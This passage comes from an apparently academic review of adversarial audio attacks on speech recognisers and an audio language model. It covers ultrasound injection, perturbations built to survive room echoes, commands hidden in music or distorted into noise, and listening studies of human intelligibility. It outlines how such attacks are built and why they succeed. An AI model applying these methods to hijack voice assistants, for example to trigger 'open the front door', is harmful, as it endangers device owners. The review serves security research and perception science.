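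The repairs described here fit this account, and none requires retraining the recogniser. *DolphinAttack* identifies the microphone's sensitivity to ultrasound as the root cause, and the iPhone that responded only at 2 centimetres had a microphone that largely resisted the attack. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector that relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes a defence made of acoustic metamaterials, structures shaped to control how sound passes through them.

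### What a room does to a perturbation

A perturbation played through a loudspeaker has the opposite problem. The microphone doesn't create the attack, and the journey through the air may destroy it. If $x$ is the original recording and $\delta$ the perturbation, the microphone's $n$th measurement is roughly

$$r_n = \sum_k h_k\,(x_{n-k} + \delta_{n-k}) + w_n.$$

Here $h_k$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $k$ measurements late, and $w_n$ is background noise. The list of $h_k$ values is called the room's impulse response because it is what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker produced a single click. It differs from room to room and changes when the loudspeaker moves.

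A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 measurements at the usual rate. The speech and the perturbation stay aligned within each echo, but the microphone picks up the direct sound and all the echoes added together. The part of the perturbation meant for the start of a vowel therefore also overlaps the speech that comes 160 measurements later. This could matter a great deal, because shifting a perturbation relative to the speech removed nearly all of its effect in the HuBERT test described above.

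Small loudspeakers also weaken or remove any part of the perturbation at very low or very high frequencies, which they reproduce badly. Background noise then masks the faintest parts of what remains. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that, in attacks on systems that identify people by voice, a timing error of less than a millisecond can defeat a small perturbation. According to the survey, most researchers still test their attacks only digitally.

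To survive playback, one perturbation has to work for many values of $h$ and $w$. It can't depend on the exact timing of individual waves, because every room changes that. Rooms change the coarse pattern of speech much less, that is, which frequencies are strong and how this changes from one speech sound to the next. People rely on that pattern to understand each other across a room. So there is some reason to expect that a perturbation made to survive playback will move towards the cues people use, and that listeners will eventually hear the hidden phrase. But the attacker can also make the perturbation louder, and listeners may then notice only more noise.

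### Commands hidden in music

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi transcribed them as commands such as "open the front door". When they gave Kaldi the files directly, all 12 commands worked, with signal-to-noise ratios from 14 to 18.6 decibels. Such files typically failed when played through a loudspeaker, so the researchers made a second set designed to withstand random noise and played it in a meeting room. Kaldi got 60% to 96% of the command words right, depending on the loudspeaker and the command.

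The commands needed much more added sound to work when the songs were played through the air. The signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 decibels, so the perturbation had more than 60% of the song's power. For the two commands tested both ways, the playback version had 22 to 26 times as much added power, relative to the song, as the direct version.

Yuan and colleagues also recruited 204 people online to listen. Depending on the type of music, 15% to 28% noticed something abnormal in the direct versions, compared with an average of 65% for the playback versions. Nobody identified a single word of a command in either set, even after playing the songs several times. Many blamed the equipment, with 40% attributing the noise to a loudspeaker or radio and only about 2% to the song itself.

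Some of their other results support the idea that sturdier perturbations become more speech-like. As they required the altered songs to tolerate more noise, the songs became less similar to the originals and more similar to a plain recording of the command, as measured by the correlation between spectral features. When they used silence in place of a song, the result sounded to them much like the command itself. But Kaldi did not recognise the command when they gave it only the difference between an altered song and the original. They suggest that bits of the song combine with the perturbation to form the speech sounds that Kaldi detects. When there is only silence, the perturbation must supply the whole command.

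They had also shortened the speech sounds in the hidden commands. They write that people typically need at least six slices of sound to make out a speech sound, while most recognisers need only three or four, but they cite no evidence for these figures. If they are right, Kaldi may have been using fairly ordinary cues that went by too quickly for listeners to make out, especially with music playing.

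Another test counts against this. Yuan and colleagues reduced the sampling rate to 70% of the original, which removes the highest frequencies. Kaldi still recognised 91% of genuine commands, but the success rate of the playback versions fell to 8%. Although the playback versions had been built to survive noise, they depended on something in the audio that Kaldi did not need in order to recognise real speech.

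Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had been unable to fool through a loudspeaker. They looked for perturbations that worked on average across hundreds of impulse responses measured in real places, then played the results in a meeting room from a loudspeaker and over FM radio. They used a four-second clip of a Bach cello suite and another of a pop song by Owl City.

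| Music | Phrase transcribed by DeepSpeech | Signal-to-noise ratio | Listeners who noticed something abnormal | Listeners who heard the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% | 0% |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% | 0% |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% | 0% |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% | 0% |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% | 0% |
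| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% | 0% |

DeepSpeech produced the exact phrase in all ten playbacks of each clip, from both the loudspeaker and the radio. This success rate is partly a result of selection, because Yakura and Sakuma tried hundreds of intermediate versions for each combination of music and phrase and reported the one with the least added sound among those that never failed. The same recordings would probably do worse in a new room. Accepting a 50% success rate let them use less added sound for every combination. For "ok google" in the pop song, for example, the ratio of music to added sound rose from 2.6 to 8.7 decibels.

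For all three phrases, the song needed less added sound than the cello. This fits Yuan and colleagues' idea that a singer's voice supplies some of the speech sounds, although one song and one cello piece are only limited evidence.

Yakura and Sakuma also tested how much the impulse responses helped. Without them, they could still get "hello world" through by designing the perturbation to withstand random noise, but it had to be more powerful than the music. It needed 22 times as much power with Bach, and 36 times as much with Owl City, as a perturbation that used impulse responses to prepare for echoes. This is good evidence that the successful perturbations differed from the fragile ones in kind and not only in volume.

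Twenty-five people recruited online listened to each clip three times. After the first playing, between 32% and 56% reported something abnormal. One said that the music "seemed a bit fuzzy", and another heard what sounded like birds. The test included no unaltered music, so some of these people might have said the same about the original. Before the second playing, the researchers told the listeners that the clip contained a voice, but still nobody wrote down the right phrase.

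For the third playing, the researchers gave listeners a list of eight phrases. Most people still said they couldn't tell. Across the six clips, 46 answers named a phrase and six of those (13%) were right, almost exactly the one in eight expected from guessing. Even with the list, the listeners had apparently picked up nothing useful about the words.

The perturbations still worked when played in a real room, and people still couldn't understand them. DeepSpeech may have been using a robust pattern that people hear only as noise. The music may also have hidden ordinary speech cues from the listeners, as the test with silence in *CommanderSong* suggests. Yakura and Sakuma's experiment can't separate these explanations, because listeners always heard the perturbation and the music together.

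### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers extended physical attacks to other systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists Metamorph (2020) and SpecPatch (2022), which both required full access to the recogniser. In *Devil's Whisper* (2020), Chen, Yuan and colleagues attacked commercial devices without such access.

Making these attacks hard to notice has been more difficult. In *CommanderSong*, the versions that survived playback were much more noticeable. Qin and colleagues, who used only simulated rooms, tried masking, but listeners still reported noise in 83% of the masked examples that could withstand echoes.

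Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tested attacks on a newer recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, using a real loudspeaker. Without simulated rooms in the design stage, more than 90% of the speech sounds in the transcript were wrong. With them, 13% were wrong, but none of ten playbacks gave the exact target. Results improved when Protopopov added a mild masking constraint, although it should have made the attack harder. Four of ten playbacks then succeeded, and only 3% of the speech sounds were wrong.

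Protopopov credits the masking for the improvement, but it may simply have come from a longer search. The procedure tightened the masking constraint only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the search for the masked version took 11.5 hours instead of one hour. Protopopov judged that the perturbation was still audible as noise, but did not run a listening test. Stricter masking would have taken more computation than was available.

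The same weakness affects language models that take sound as input. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked one of these models, Qwen2-Audio. When they fed it short bursts of crafted noise directly, it produced the phrase they had chosen, such as "Hey Qwen", in every trial. They report that noise designed to tolerate delays and background sound also worked when played through the air.

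They also tried to disrupt other people's speech with a single noise, made without knowing what anyone would say. The noise was much less effective than perturbations tailored to one recording. At the fainter of two levels, and without being played through a speaker, it changed 28% of the words in the transcripts, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength.

The clearest recent evidence that an attack can survive a room without much audible noise comes from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. They did not add a signal to the waveform. They converted each recording into the internal features of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, changed those features slightly, and turned the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates speech. If $E$ is the conversion and $V$ the vocoder, the altered recording is

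$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta).$$

To test this untargeted attack, Liao and colleagues played 100 altered English utterances through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded them with phones. The recogniser got 78.23% of the words wrong, compared with 7.45% for unaltered utterances played and re-recorded in the same way. In a separate experiment without playback, Whisper got 75.43% of words wrong on other recordings altered by the same method. Playing the audio through the air seems to have weakened the attack very little.

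Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals in direct comparison. When they transcribed altered recordings, they got 5.47% of the words wrong. None of the earlier physical attacks did this well, and the method may be the reason. A vocoder tends to produce speech-like sound, so the altered recording probably sounds like slightly different speech, which carries well through a room and is easy for a listener to accept.

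The recordings also misled systems that were not used to design them. Without playback, word error rates were about 53% for a larger version of Whisper, 40% for a HuBERT recogniser and 42% for one based on wav2vec 2.0. The perturbation evidently affected something that these recognisers share and that listeners ignore or don't need. This counts against the expectation that a perturbation robust enough to work in a real room must also change what people hear, although a targeted attack may still be harder to hide.

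Liao and colleagues call the physical test preliminary. They used three speakers and a fixed playback volume, and have not yet varied the distance, the room or the background noise. The listening test was small and separate from the playback test, and they do not report the same volunteers' error rate on the original recordings. Still, the gap between 5% and 78% is so large that a better listening test is unlikely to close it.

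## Listening experiments with commands that people hear as noise

In most of the experiments so far, a recogniser's transcript changed while people went on hearing the same words or music. Researchers have also produced the opposite effect by distorting a spoken command until people can no longer make out the words, though the recogniser still transcribes it correctly. If people really can't understand the distorted version, this is excess invariance, because the recogniser produces the same transcript for clear speech and for what people hear as noise. It has been harder to establish that people can't understand the command than that the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

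### Keeping only what the recogniser uses

These commands are possible because the spectrogram stage turns many different sounds into nearly the same numbers. An attacker can therefore replace a recording with a sound that gives similar numbers but lacks much of what listeners rely on. The attacker looks for a level of distortion strong enough that people don't understand the command but mild enough that the recogniser still recognises it.

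Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues introduced the attack in *Cocaine Noodles* (2015). The title is a phrase that Google's phone assistant often mistook for "OK Google". The researchers distorted five commands, including "OK Google" and instructions to open a website or send a text message, and checked that the distorted versions still worked on an Android phone. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to write down what they heard. Listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for a correct answer.

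To score a transcription, Vaidya and colleagues counted the speech sounds that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn it into the real command, then divided by the number of sounds in the command. For "OK Google", more than 95% of listeners transcribed the clear version perfectly, which gives a score of 0. The median score for the distorted version was 1, meaning the transcription needed as many corrections as the command had sounds. The difference was smaller for the commands to make a call or send a text, where context may have given clues. More listeners guessed facebook.com than xkcd.com, a much less popular website, so they were probably combining the sounds they could make out with their expectations.

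To choose these commands, two of the researchers listened to about 500 candidates each, and the team favoured those that Mechanical Turk listeners found hard to understand. An attacker would do the same, since an attack needs only one clip that works. But this selection probably makes the gap between people and machines look wider than it is for distorted speech in general.

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the attack with three commands and two phones. Four of the researchers judged whether each listener's transcription had the right meaning, without knowing whether the listener had heard a clear or a distorted clip.

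| Command | Clear: people | Clear: phones | Distorted: people | Distorted: phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 89% | 90% | 22% | 95% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 69% | 75% | 24% | 45% |
| "Call 911" | 87% | 90% | 94% | 40% |

The attack fully worked only for "OK Google". Distortion made "turn on airplane mode" harder for both people and phones to recognize, but made "call 911" harder only for the phones. The researchers had picked the "call 911" clip because they thought it was unintelligible, so even specialists can badly misjudge what other people will understand. They suggest that Americans may know the phrase too well to miss it. The figures for people and phones aren't strictly comparable, since the phone tests included background noise and the listeners could replay the clips.

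Carlini and colleagues had much more success against CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew completely. Sphinx uses statistical summaries of each speech sound, rather than a neural network, to estimate which sounds a recording contains, then searches for the most likely words. The researchers built a new sound to fit these summaries instead of distorting a recording, and kept each speech sound very short. The result sounds rather like white noise. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 playbacks through a loudspeaker.

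When Carlini and colleagues asked people to transcribe hidden commands, only one of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 (74%) for clear speech. In another test, they put a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases and asked people to transcribe the whole recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the command. The researchers concluded that most listeners "believed our audio was not speech", but this doesn't follow, because someone who heard a garbled voice and couldn't make out a single word might also have skipped it.

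### An attack without a listening test

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, extended the attack to neural networks. They altered commands in ways that barely affect the numbers a recogniser receives but make the sound rough and broken to a listener. They tested ten speech recognisers, including DeepSpeech and several commercial services, and two systems that identify people by voice. When they supplied the altered recordings as files, they found versions that worked on all 12 systems. When they played recordings through a loudspeaker, DeepSpeech recognised all 15 clips they tried, and six other recognisers got 20 of 24 right.

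The attack exploits the processing that comes before the neural network. Abdullah and colleagues point out that making the network more robust would not help much, because it receives virtually the same input whether the command is clear or distorted. The system as a whole does have excess invariance, but much of it comes from the features that engineers chose, so it is weak evidence about the features that the network learned.

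Abdullah and colleagues did not test whether people could understand the clips. They objected that online listeners differ in age, first language, hearing and equipment, and that with a small study they would be "merely reporting anecdotes". Instead, they relied on published research about hearing and chose the worst-sounding clips themselves. Their objections are reasons to run a better-controlled test. The listeners in *Hidden Voice Commands* also differed in all these ways, yet they understood most of the clear recordings. General findings about hearing can explain why a distortion makes speech harder to follow, but they can't establish that nobody will understand a particular command.

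Abdullah and colleagues withhold the text of the commands from their demonstration page because, they warn, the clips become understandable as soon as a listener knows the text. The clips may still contain speech cues that people can use with a little help, or people who know the text may merely imagine that they hear it. To find out, researchers need a test in which imagining the words doesn't improve the score.

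### Five experiments with a choice of answers

Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, argue that free transcription, in which people simply write down what they hear, underestimates what they perceive. One reason is that researchers usually count a transcription as right only if it conveys the whole command. Suppose a listener has a one-in-four chance of catching each word of a five-word command, independently of the others. The probabilities of catching every word and of catching at least one are

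$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^5 \approx 0.001 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^5 \approx 0.76.$$

This listener would pick up something from most commands and still score practically zero. In Carlini and colleagues' test against Sphinx, about a quarter of the transcriptions shared at least one word with the command, though some of the matches may have been lucky guesses or words like "a".

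People also have to decide what is worth reporting. Someone with a vague impression of the word "picture" may write nothing, or write something else that seems to make more sense. If the listener has to choose between two answers, that impression can raise the score above the 50% expected from guessing. Lepori and Firestone compare these listeners to patients with damage to the visual part of the brain who can't describe a line but can choose correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

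A forced choice also guards against the opposite error, in which listeners report understanding sounds that have no meaning. Some of the 20 volunteers did this in an experiment described in *PhantomSound* (2023). Such reports can make a listener seem perceptive in a survey, but they don't raise the listener's score on a test with right and wrong answers. Researchers already used forced choices to test whether people notice faint perturbations, as Schwarzer and colleagues did. Lepori and Firestone used them to test whether people understand words.

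They made their commands with Carlini and colleagues' program for attacking Sphinx, using the version whose commands listeners had understood least. When people transcribed a sample of these clips after one hearing, they got 0.6% right, compared with 97% for clear synthetic speech. Another group could replay the clips as often as they liked and got 0% right, compared with 99.1% for clear speech. Judged by transcription, the new clips were as unintelligible as the earlier ones.

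Lepori and Firestone recruited a different group of 100 people on Mechanical Turk for each of the five main experiments and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality. The results remained statistically significant when the researchers included the people who failed.

In the first experiment, people heard pairs of clips and chose the one that contained English. One clip was a distorted version of a familiar phrase, such as "laughter is the best medicine", and the other was the same clip played backwards, so both had the same length, loudness and frequencies. Listeners chose correctly 70.6% of the time. With the five clips from the 2016 study, the score was 68.9%. Only 56 of the 100 people in the main version passed the checks. Lepori and Firestone repeated the experiment with clearer reminders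 and kept more people, but the score was lower, at 63.8%.

The second experiment was harder because people heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it contained speech. They were right 62.2% of the time, with similar scores for forward clips (63.0%) and reversed ones (61.5%), so they weren't just calling everything speech. But they may have done this without understanding any words. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing them backwards reverses this pattern. That difference alone may have been enough for people to tell the clips apart.

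The third experiment tested whether people understood any of the content. Lepori and Firestone removed the last word from 20 phrases and asked listeners to choose the right ending. After hearing the distorted version of "It is no use crying over spilled", a listener might choose between "milk" and "medicine". The wrong option always came from another phrase in the experiment. Listeners chose correctly 67.6% of the time and did better than chance on 19 of the 20 phrases.

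In the fourth experiment, the options appeared only after the clip had finished. Otherwise, a listener might have seen the word "medicine", thought of "laughter is the best medicine", replayed the clip and only then heard the words. Listeners scored 67.8% overall and 69.8% when they chose not to replay the clip.

In the fifth experiment, people heard an arithmetic problem such as "six minus two" and chose between two answers. There were 110 possible problems, and listeners could no longer use a familiar phrase to fill in what they had missed. They got 64.6% right. Someone who caught only "minus" could have beaten chance by picking the smaller number, because more subtractions have small answers than large ones. But when Lepori and Firestone looked only at the problems where this kind of strategy would give the wrong answer, listeners still got 67.8% right.

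| Task | Correct answers (50% by chance) | Share of answers known, if listeners guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the clip that contains speech | 70.6% | 41% |
| Label a single clip as speech or not | 62.2% | 24% |
| Complete a phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| Complete a phrase, with options shown afterwards | 67.8% | 36% |
| Solve a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

### How much the listeners understood

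The last column of the table is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimate for Qin and colleagues' listeners, so a score of $c$ means that people knew a share $2c - 1$ of the answers. That share is about 29% for the sums, though people probably had weak evidence about many sums rather than complete knowledge of a few. Either way, they understood far less than they would of clear synthetic speech, which people transcribe almost perfectly without any options to choose from.

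People also do worse than Sphinx when both have to produce the whole phrase. Carlini and colleagues report that Sphinx correctly transcribed over 90% of the phrases they built when it received the files directly, whereas Lepori and Firestone's listeners correctly transcribed at most 0.6%. The five experiments refute the claim that people hear these commands as nothing but noise, but they don't show that people understand them nearly as well as Sphinx does.

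Lepori and Firestone slightly overstate when they write that the sums required people to understand every word. A listener who hears "six" and "two" but misses the word between them knows that the answer is either eight or four, and the two options will usually include only one of these. But that listener still has to hear both numbers, so the sums are the best evidence that some listeners understood most of a command.

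The options could have helped even in the fourth experiment. Listeners who didn't replay the clip still remembered it, and the word "medicine" may have helped them make sense of what they remembered. Listeners also chose when to replay, so the clips they played once may have been the easier ones. For both phrase experiments, Lepori and Firestone had chosen the 20 phrases that listeners most often classified correctly in the second experiment, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary commands.

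The results still show that the clips contained information people could use, because the options would not have helped otherwise. Giving listeners options doesn't automatically make them seem to understand. Yakura and Sakuma's listeners had a list of eight possible phrases, and their few answers were no better than guesses.

The same dispute has arisen over images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that look like television static but that image classifiers label as objects. In one experiment, 200 people saw eight of these pictures at once and picked the best match for a label such as "robin". According to Lepori and Firestone, people in this kind of test can often anticipate the classifier's label. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed earlier data and ran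 five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and classifiers, which depended on the images and the design of the test, and they found none for images made by some well-known methods.

This matters for the speech experiments because the wrong options were mostly easy to rule out. A listener who catches only "crying" can choose "milk" over "medicine". Scores might be much lower if the options sounded alike, such as two sums that differ in one number. Lepori and Firestone call their work a case study and say it covers only one way of making such commands. In their 2020 preprint, also called *Can you hear me now?*, they wrote that insensitive tests can "underestimate" the overlap between human and machine perception. By 2022 they had changed this to "misestimate", since a better test could also reveal a difference that a cruder one had missed.

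Their choice of recogniser is a more serious limitation. They argue that the results are all the more impressive because Sphinx is not a neural network and few people would expect it to resemble the brain. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks Sphinx and human listeners have nothing in common. But Sphinx starts from features partly modelled on human hearing, so a sound built to fit those features is likely to retain some cues that people can use. A neural network might respond to patterns much less like ordinary speech, and we can't learn from these experiments whether people would understand any of those.

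### Listening tests with neural recognisers

Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, tested a neural recogniser with clearly spoken nonsense. When they said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times, it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". They then tried nonsense words that rhymed with real commands. In around 2,000 tests, they found 15 sequences that triggered one of five commands. They combined these with 15 nonsense versions of "Hey Google" and played all 225 combinations aloud, and four worked.

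Bispham and colleagues asked native English speakers whether they heard any meaning in the successful sequences and, if so, what it was. The listeners found the sequences incomprehensible, but they could answer that the sounds meant nothing, whereas the recogniser searched for real words that matched them. It also used earlier words to predict later ones, so one mistake could make another more likely. If people had to choose which household command a nonsense phrase most resembled, many might well pick the one it rhymes with. Some of the apparent difference in perception may therefore come from the different answers available to the listeners and the recogniser.

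In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked four commercial recognisers with altered synthetic speech that sounds like stuttering. When they supplied the audio as files, the attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time on average. Listeners did much worse than the recognisers, with a word error rate of 80% and a character error rate of 71%. The word error rate also counts words that a listener adds by mistake, so they must have got at least 20% of the words right, even without a list of options.

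The results also depend on whether people listen over loudspeakers or headphones. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people heard ordinary songs and clips with hidden commands. Over loudspeakers, they described 72% of the clips with commands as noisy audio, 13% as normal audio and 15% as audio with background speech. They recognised only 3.68% of the commands, even after hearing the clips again. On average, they transcribed 94% of the command words incorrectly over loudspeakers and 72% over headphones.

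This supports Abdullah and colleagues' worry about equipment, and suggests that people are able to hear some of what they miss over a loudspeaker. The test may also have missed some understanding, because only people who reported background speech had to write down what they heard. Someone who described a clip as noisy may still have been able to pick its command from a short list. None of these three studies asked listeners to do that, so the evidence that people can't understand commands aimed at neural recognisers is weaker than the low transcription scores suggest.

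### Speech that people follow and recognisers lose

People can also understand speech that recognisers get wrong. Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, overlaid recordings of English sentences with the same speech played backwards. They call the reversed speech a vocal mask because it sounds like a voice but contains no words. They tested it at several levels on five recognisers and on seven people wearing headphones. The table gives the percentage of words that each got wrong.

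| Level of the reversed speech | DeepSpeech | wav2letter | Kaldi | CMU Sphinx | Julius | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 16% | 32% | 35% | 76% | 7% |
| 20 dB below the original | 23% | 18% | 37% | 63% | 79% | 8% |
| 15 dB below | 35% | 26% | 48% | 68% | 78% | 10% |
| 10 dB below | 63% | 42% | 62% | 94% | 85% | 28% |
| 5 dB below | 82% | 65% | 77% | 102% | 93% | 36% |
| Equal | 103% | 87% | 90% | 126% | 99% | 77% |

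When the reversed speech was 15 decibels below the original, people got 10% of the words wrong, while the recognisers got between 26% and 78% wrong. Tay and colleagues think people use their knowledge of language to fill in the sounds they miss. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to interpret the comparison cautiously, because a listener who guesses a covered word from the rest of the sentence may not have heard more of it than the recogniser detected.

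The gap varies a lot between recognisers. Julius already got 76% of the words wrong in the clean recordings, so its failure on the masked ones means very little. DeepSpeech gives a fairer comparison because it did well on clean speech. Its error rate rose by 50 percentage points with the mask at 10 decibels below the original. Wav2letter's rose by 26 points, not much more than the 21-point rise for people.

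Even that small difference is uncertain. There were seven listeners and seven types of recording, including one made with a different attack, and each listener transcribed 34 recordings of a single type. Each human result therefore appears to come from one person, and some of the differences between levels may only be differences between listeners.

More recent recognisers, such as Canary and Parakeet, transcribe speech far better over background music and noise. Reversed speech may be harder for them because it resembles a second person talking, but the large gaps that Tay and colleagues measured with older systems probably overstate how much worse current recognisers perform than people.

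## Experiments with sounds that a model treats as equivalent to speech

People who make hidden commands usually keep only the clips that are hardest for listeners to understand, so their results are a poor guide to what a recogniser ignores in general. Model metamers avoid this bias. They are synthetic sounds that match the activity a recording produces at one stage of a model, and the procedure for making them favours neither intelligible nor unintelligible sounds.

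These experiments borrow an idea from research on colour vision. A computer screen can imitate the yellow of a street lamp by mixing red and green light, because the mixture excites the eye's colour receptors the same way the lamp does. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look identical. Such pairs reveal what information the eye discards. Feather, Durango and colleagues used the same principle in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) to find out what neural networks discard from images and speech.

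### How to build a metamer

Suppose a two-second recording has the word "market" in the middle. The researcher feeds it to the model and stores the activity $A$ of every unit at, say, the sixth stage. The researcher then feeds in very faint white noise, which favours no particular word, and measures its activity $A'$ at the same stage. The mismatch between the two is

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert},$$

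where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. If the stage had only two units, with activities of 3 and 4 for the recording and 3 and 3 for the noise, the mismatch would be $1/5 = 0.2$. A perfect match would give 0.

A program then calculates how a tiny change to each number in the noise would affect the mismatch, and adjusts all the numbers to reduce it, leaving the model unchanged. In their 2023 experiments, Feather and colleagues repeated this step 24,000 times for each metamer. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of calculation to attack DeepSpeech, but they changed the model's answer while keeping the sound close to the original. A metamer has to produce the same response in the model as the original sound, however much the two sounds differ.

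Many units output zero whenever their input is negative. Faint noise leaves a lot of them at zero, where a small change in the sound has no effect on their output, so the program can't use them to calculate how to adjust the sound. Feather and colleagues worked around this problem by having the program calculate its adjustments as if the units at the matched stage always responded to small changes.

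In the networks studied, each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. If two sounds produce identical activity at the sixth stage, they also produce identical activity at the seventh and lead to the same final decision, although the earlier stages may respond to them quite differently. The set of sounds that a model treats as equivalent can therefore grow from one stage to the next but cannot shrink.

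If the model discards only what people also ignore when they recognise words, people should hear "market" in the recording's metamers from every stage. A metamer may sound strange, or like another speaker, as long as people can still recognise the word. If people recognise metamers from the third stage but not from the sixth, then somewhere between those stages the model has lost information that people need. Attacks judged only by the model's transcript can't show where the model and people start to differ.

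### Checking that the match succeeded

A sound that started as noise might be unintelligible only because the program had not turned it into a proper match, so Feather and colleagues excluded any metamer that failed either of two checks.

The first check was whether a metamer matched its original better than chance. The researchers took a million random pairs of recordings from the training data and measured how similar the model's activity was within each pair. The activity for a metamer and its original had to be more similar than in the random pairs on three measures. Two were correlations, and the third was a signal-to-noise ratio that treats the activity for the original as the signal and the mismatch as the noise. In the two-unit example above, this ratio would be $10\log_{10}(25/1) \approx 14$ decibels.

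For the second check, the model had to give the metamer the same word label as the original recording. Very few sounds passed the first check but failed this one.

Matching better than random pairs is a fairly easy test to pass, since two unrelated recordings usually have little in common. The matches were much better than that, with correlations typically close to 1. The small remaining mismatch could in principle have contained the details that people needed. Feather and colleagues tested this for their image networks and found that metamers with slightly worse matches were no harder for people to recognise.

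### Aliasing in the first experiments

In 2019, Feather and colleagues found that people could recognise metamers from the early layers of image and audio networks but not those from deeper layers. They traced part of this failure in the audio networks to pooling, which combines neighbouring values into fewer values.

Suppose an internal signal alternates between 1 and −1, and the network keeps every second value, starting with the first 1. The remaining values are all 1, as they would be for a constant signal of 1. This error, known as aliasing, makes a fast fluctuation look like a steady level, and no later stage can detect it. The usual remedy is to smooth the signal before discarding values. Averaging each pair of neighbours turns the alternating signal into 0 and leaves the constant one at 1, so the two remain distinct.

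When Feather and colleagues modified the audio networks to reduce aliasing, people recognised more of the metamers. Some of the excess invariance therefore came from an engineering shortcut, much as the hidden commands of Abdullah and colleagues exploited the processing before the network. But metamers from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable, and aliasing can't fully explain those.

### Twenty listeners and 793 words

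For their larger 2023 study, Feather and colleagues trained two networks to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Both took a cochleagram as input. CochCNN9 has nine convolutional stages, and CochResNet50 adapts a much deeper design from image recognition. They are "standard" networks in this section, meaning that neither was trained to resist attacks.

The researchers chose 400 clips of clear speech from readings of the *Wall Street Journal*, each with a different word in the middle, and made metamers from several stages of both networks. Twenty people took the test online. Each person heard any given clip in only one version, either the original or one metamer, so nobody could recognise a distorted word by remembering the clear one. Listeners typed their answer and had to choose one of 793 permitted words, which appeared on the screen as they typed. Random guessing would be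 right about 0.13% of the time.

Feather and colleagues screened listeners more strictly than most of the researchers who tested adversarial audio. Across their six listening experiments, 377 people took a short test to check that they were wearing headphones, and 224 passed. Of these, 154 passed a practice round and went on to a main experiment. The researchers then removed people who left early, reported hearing loss or missed more than one of 16 easy words, which left 120 for the final analysis. These 120 recognised ordinary speech about as well as laboratory listeners in 2019, who scored 86%.

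People recognised metamers from the early stages of both networks but did much worse with those from late stages, which sounded like noise. The networks still recognised their own metamers, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had excluded any metamer that changed the network's answer. The finding is therefore the fall in human recognition, which was far too large to be due to chance ($P < 0.0001$ for each network).

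The passing results at early stages are less informative, since people recognise metamers from those stages because they closely resemble the original recording.

Feather told MIT News that the unrecognisable images and sounds lack any features a person could use to classify them, but this may be an overstatement for the sounds. A listener who catches only the first consonant of a word might narrow the 793 choices to 40 and would then guess correctly 2.5% of the time, which would look like complete failure on a graph. The same listener could score close to 100% when choosing between two words with different first consonants. Lepori and Firestone found partial understanding of this kind in hidden commands, but Feather and colleagues did not give their listeners a short list.

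The objection is weaker for images, where people chose among only 16 categories and still did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages. Their wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so people probably weren't picking up partial information.

The two audio networks would fail the metamer test even if listeners partly understood their metamers. If a network shared people's invariances, its metamers would be about as recognisable as ordinary speech, and catching the occasional consonant falls far short of that. The standard for hidden commands was different, because their makers needed to show that people understood practically nothing.

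### Networks that predict the brain and still fail

The failure is surprising because these networks are among the best models of hearing. Researchers can use the activity of the networks' units to predict how strongly different parts of a person's auditory cortex respond to natural sounds. Feather and colleagues tested whether the networks that best predict brain responses also have the most recognisable metamers. They tested 17 audio networks, with two basic designs and various kinds of training, using brain scans of eight people listening to 165 natural sounds.

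Across the whole auditory cortex, there was practically no relationship (correlation −0.06). In the region that responds most to speech, the correlation was 0.58, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.78, so a moderate relationship in that region remains possible.

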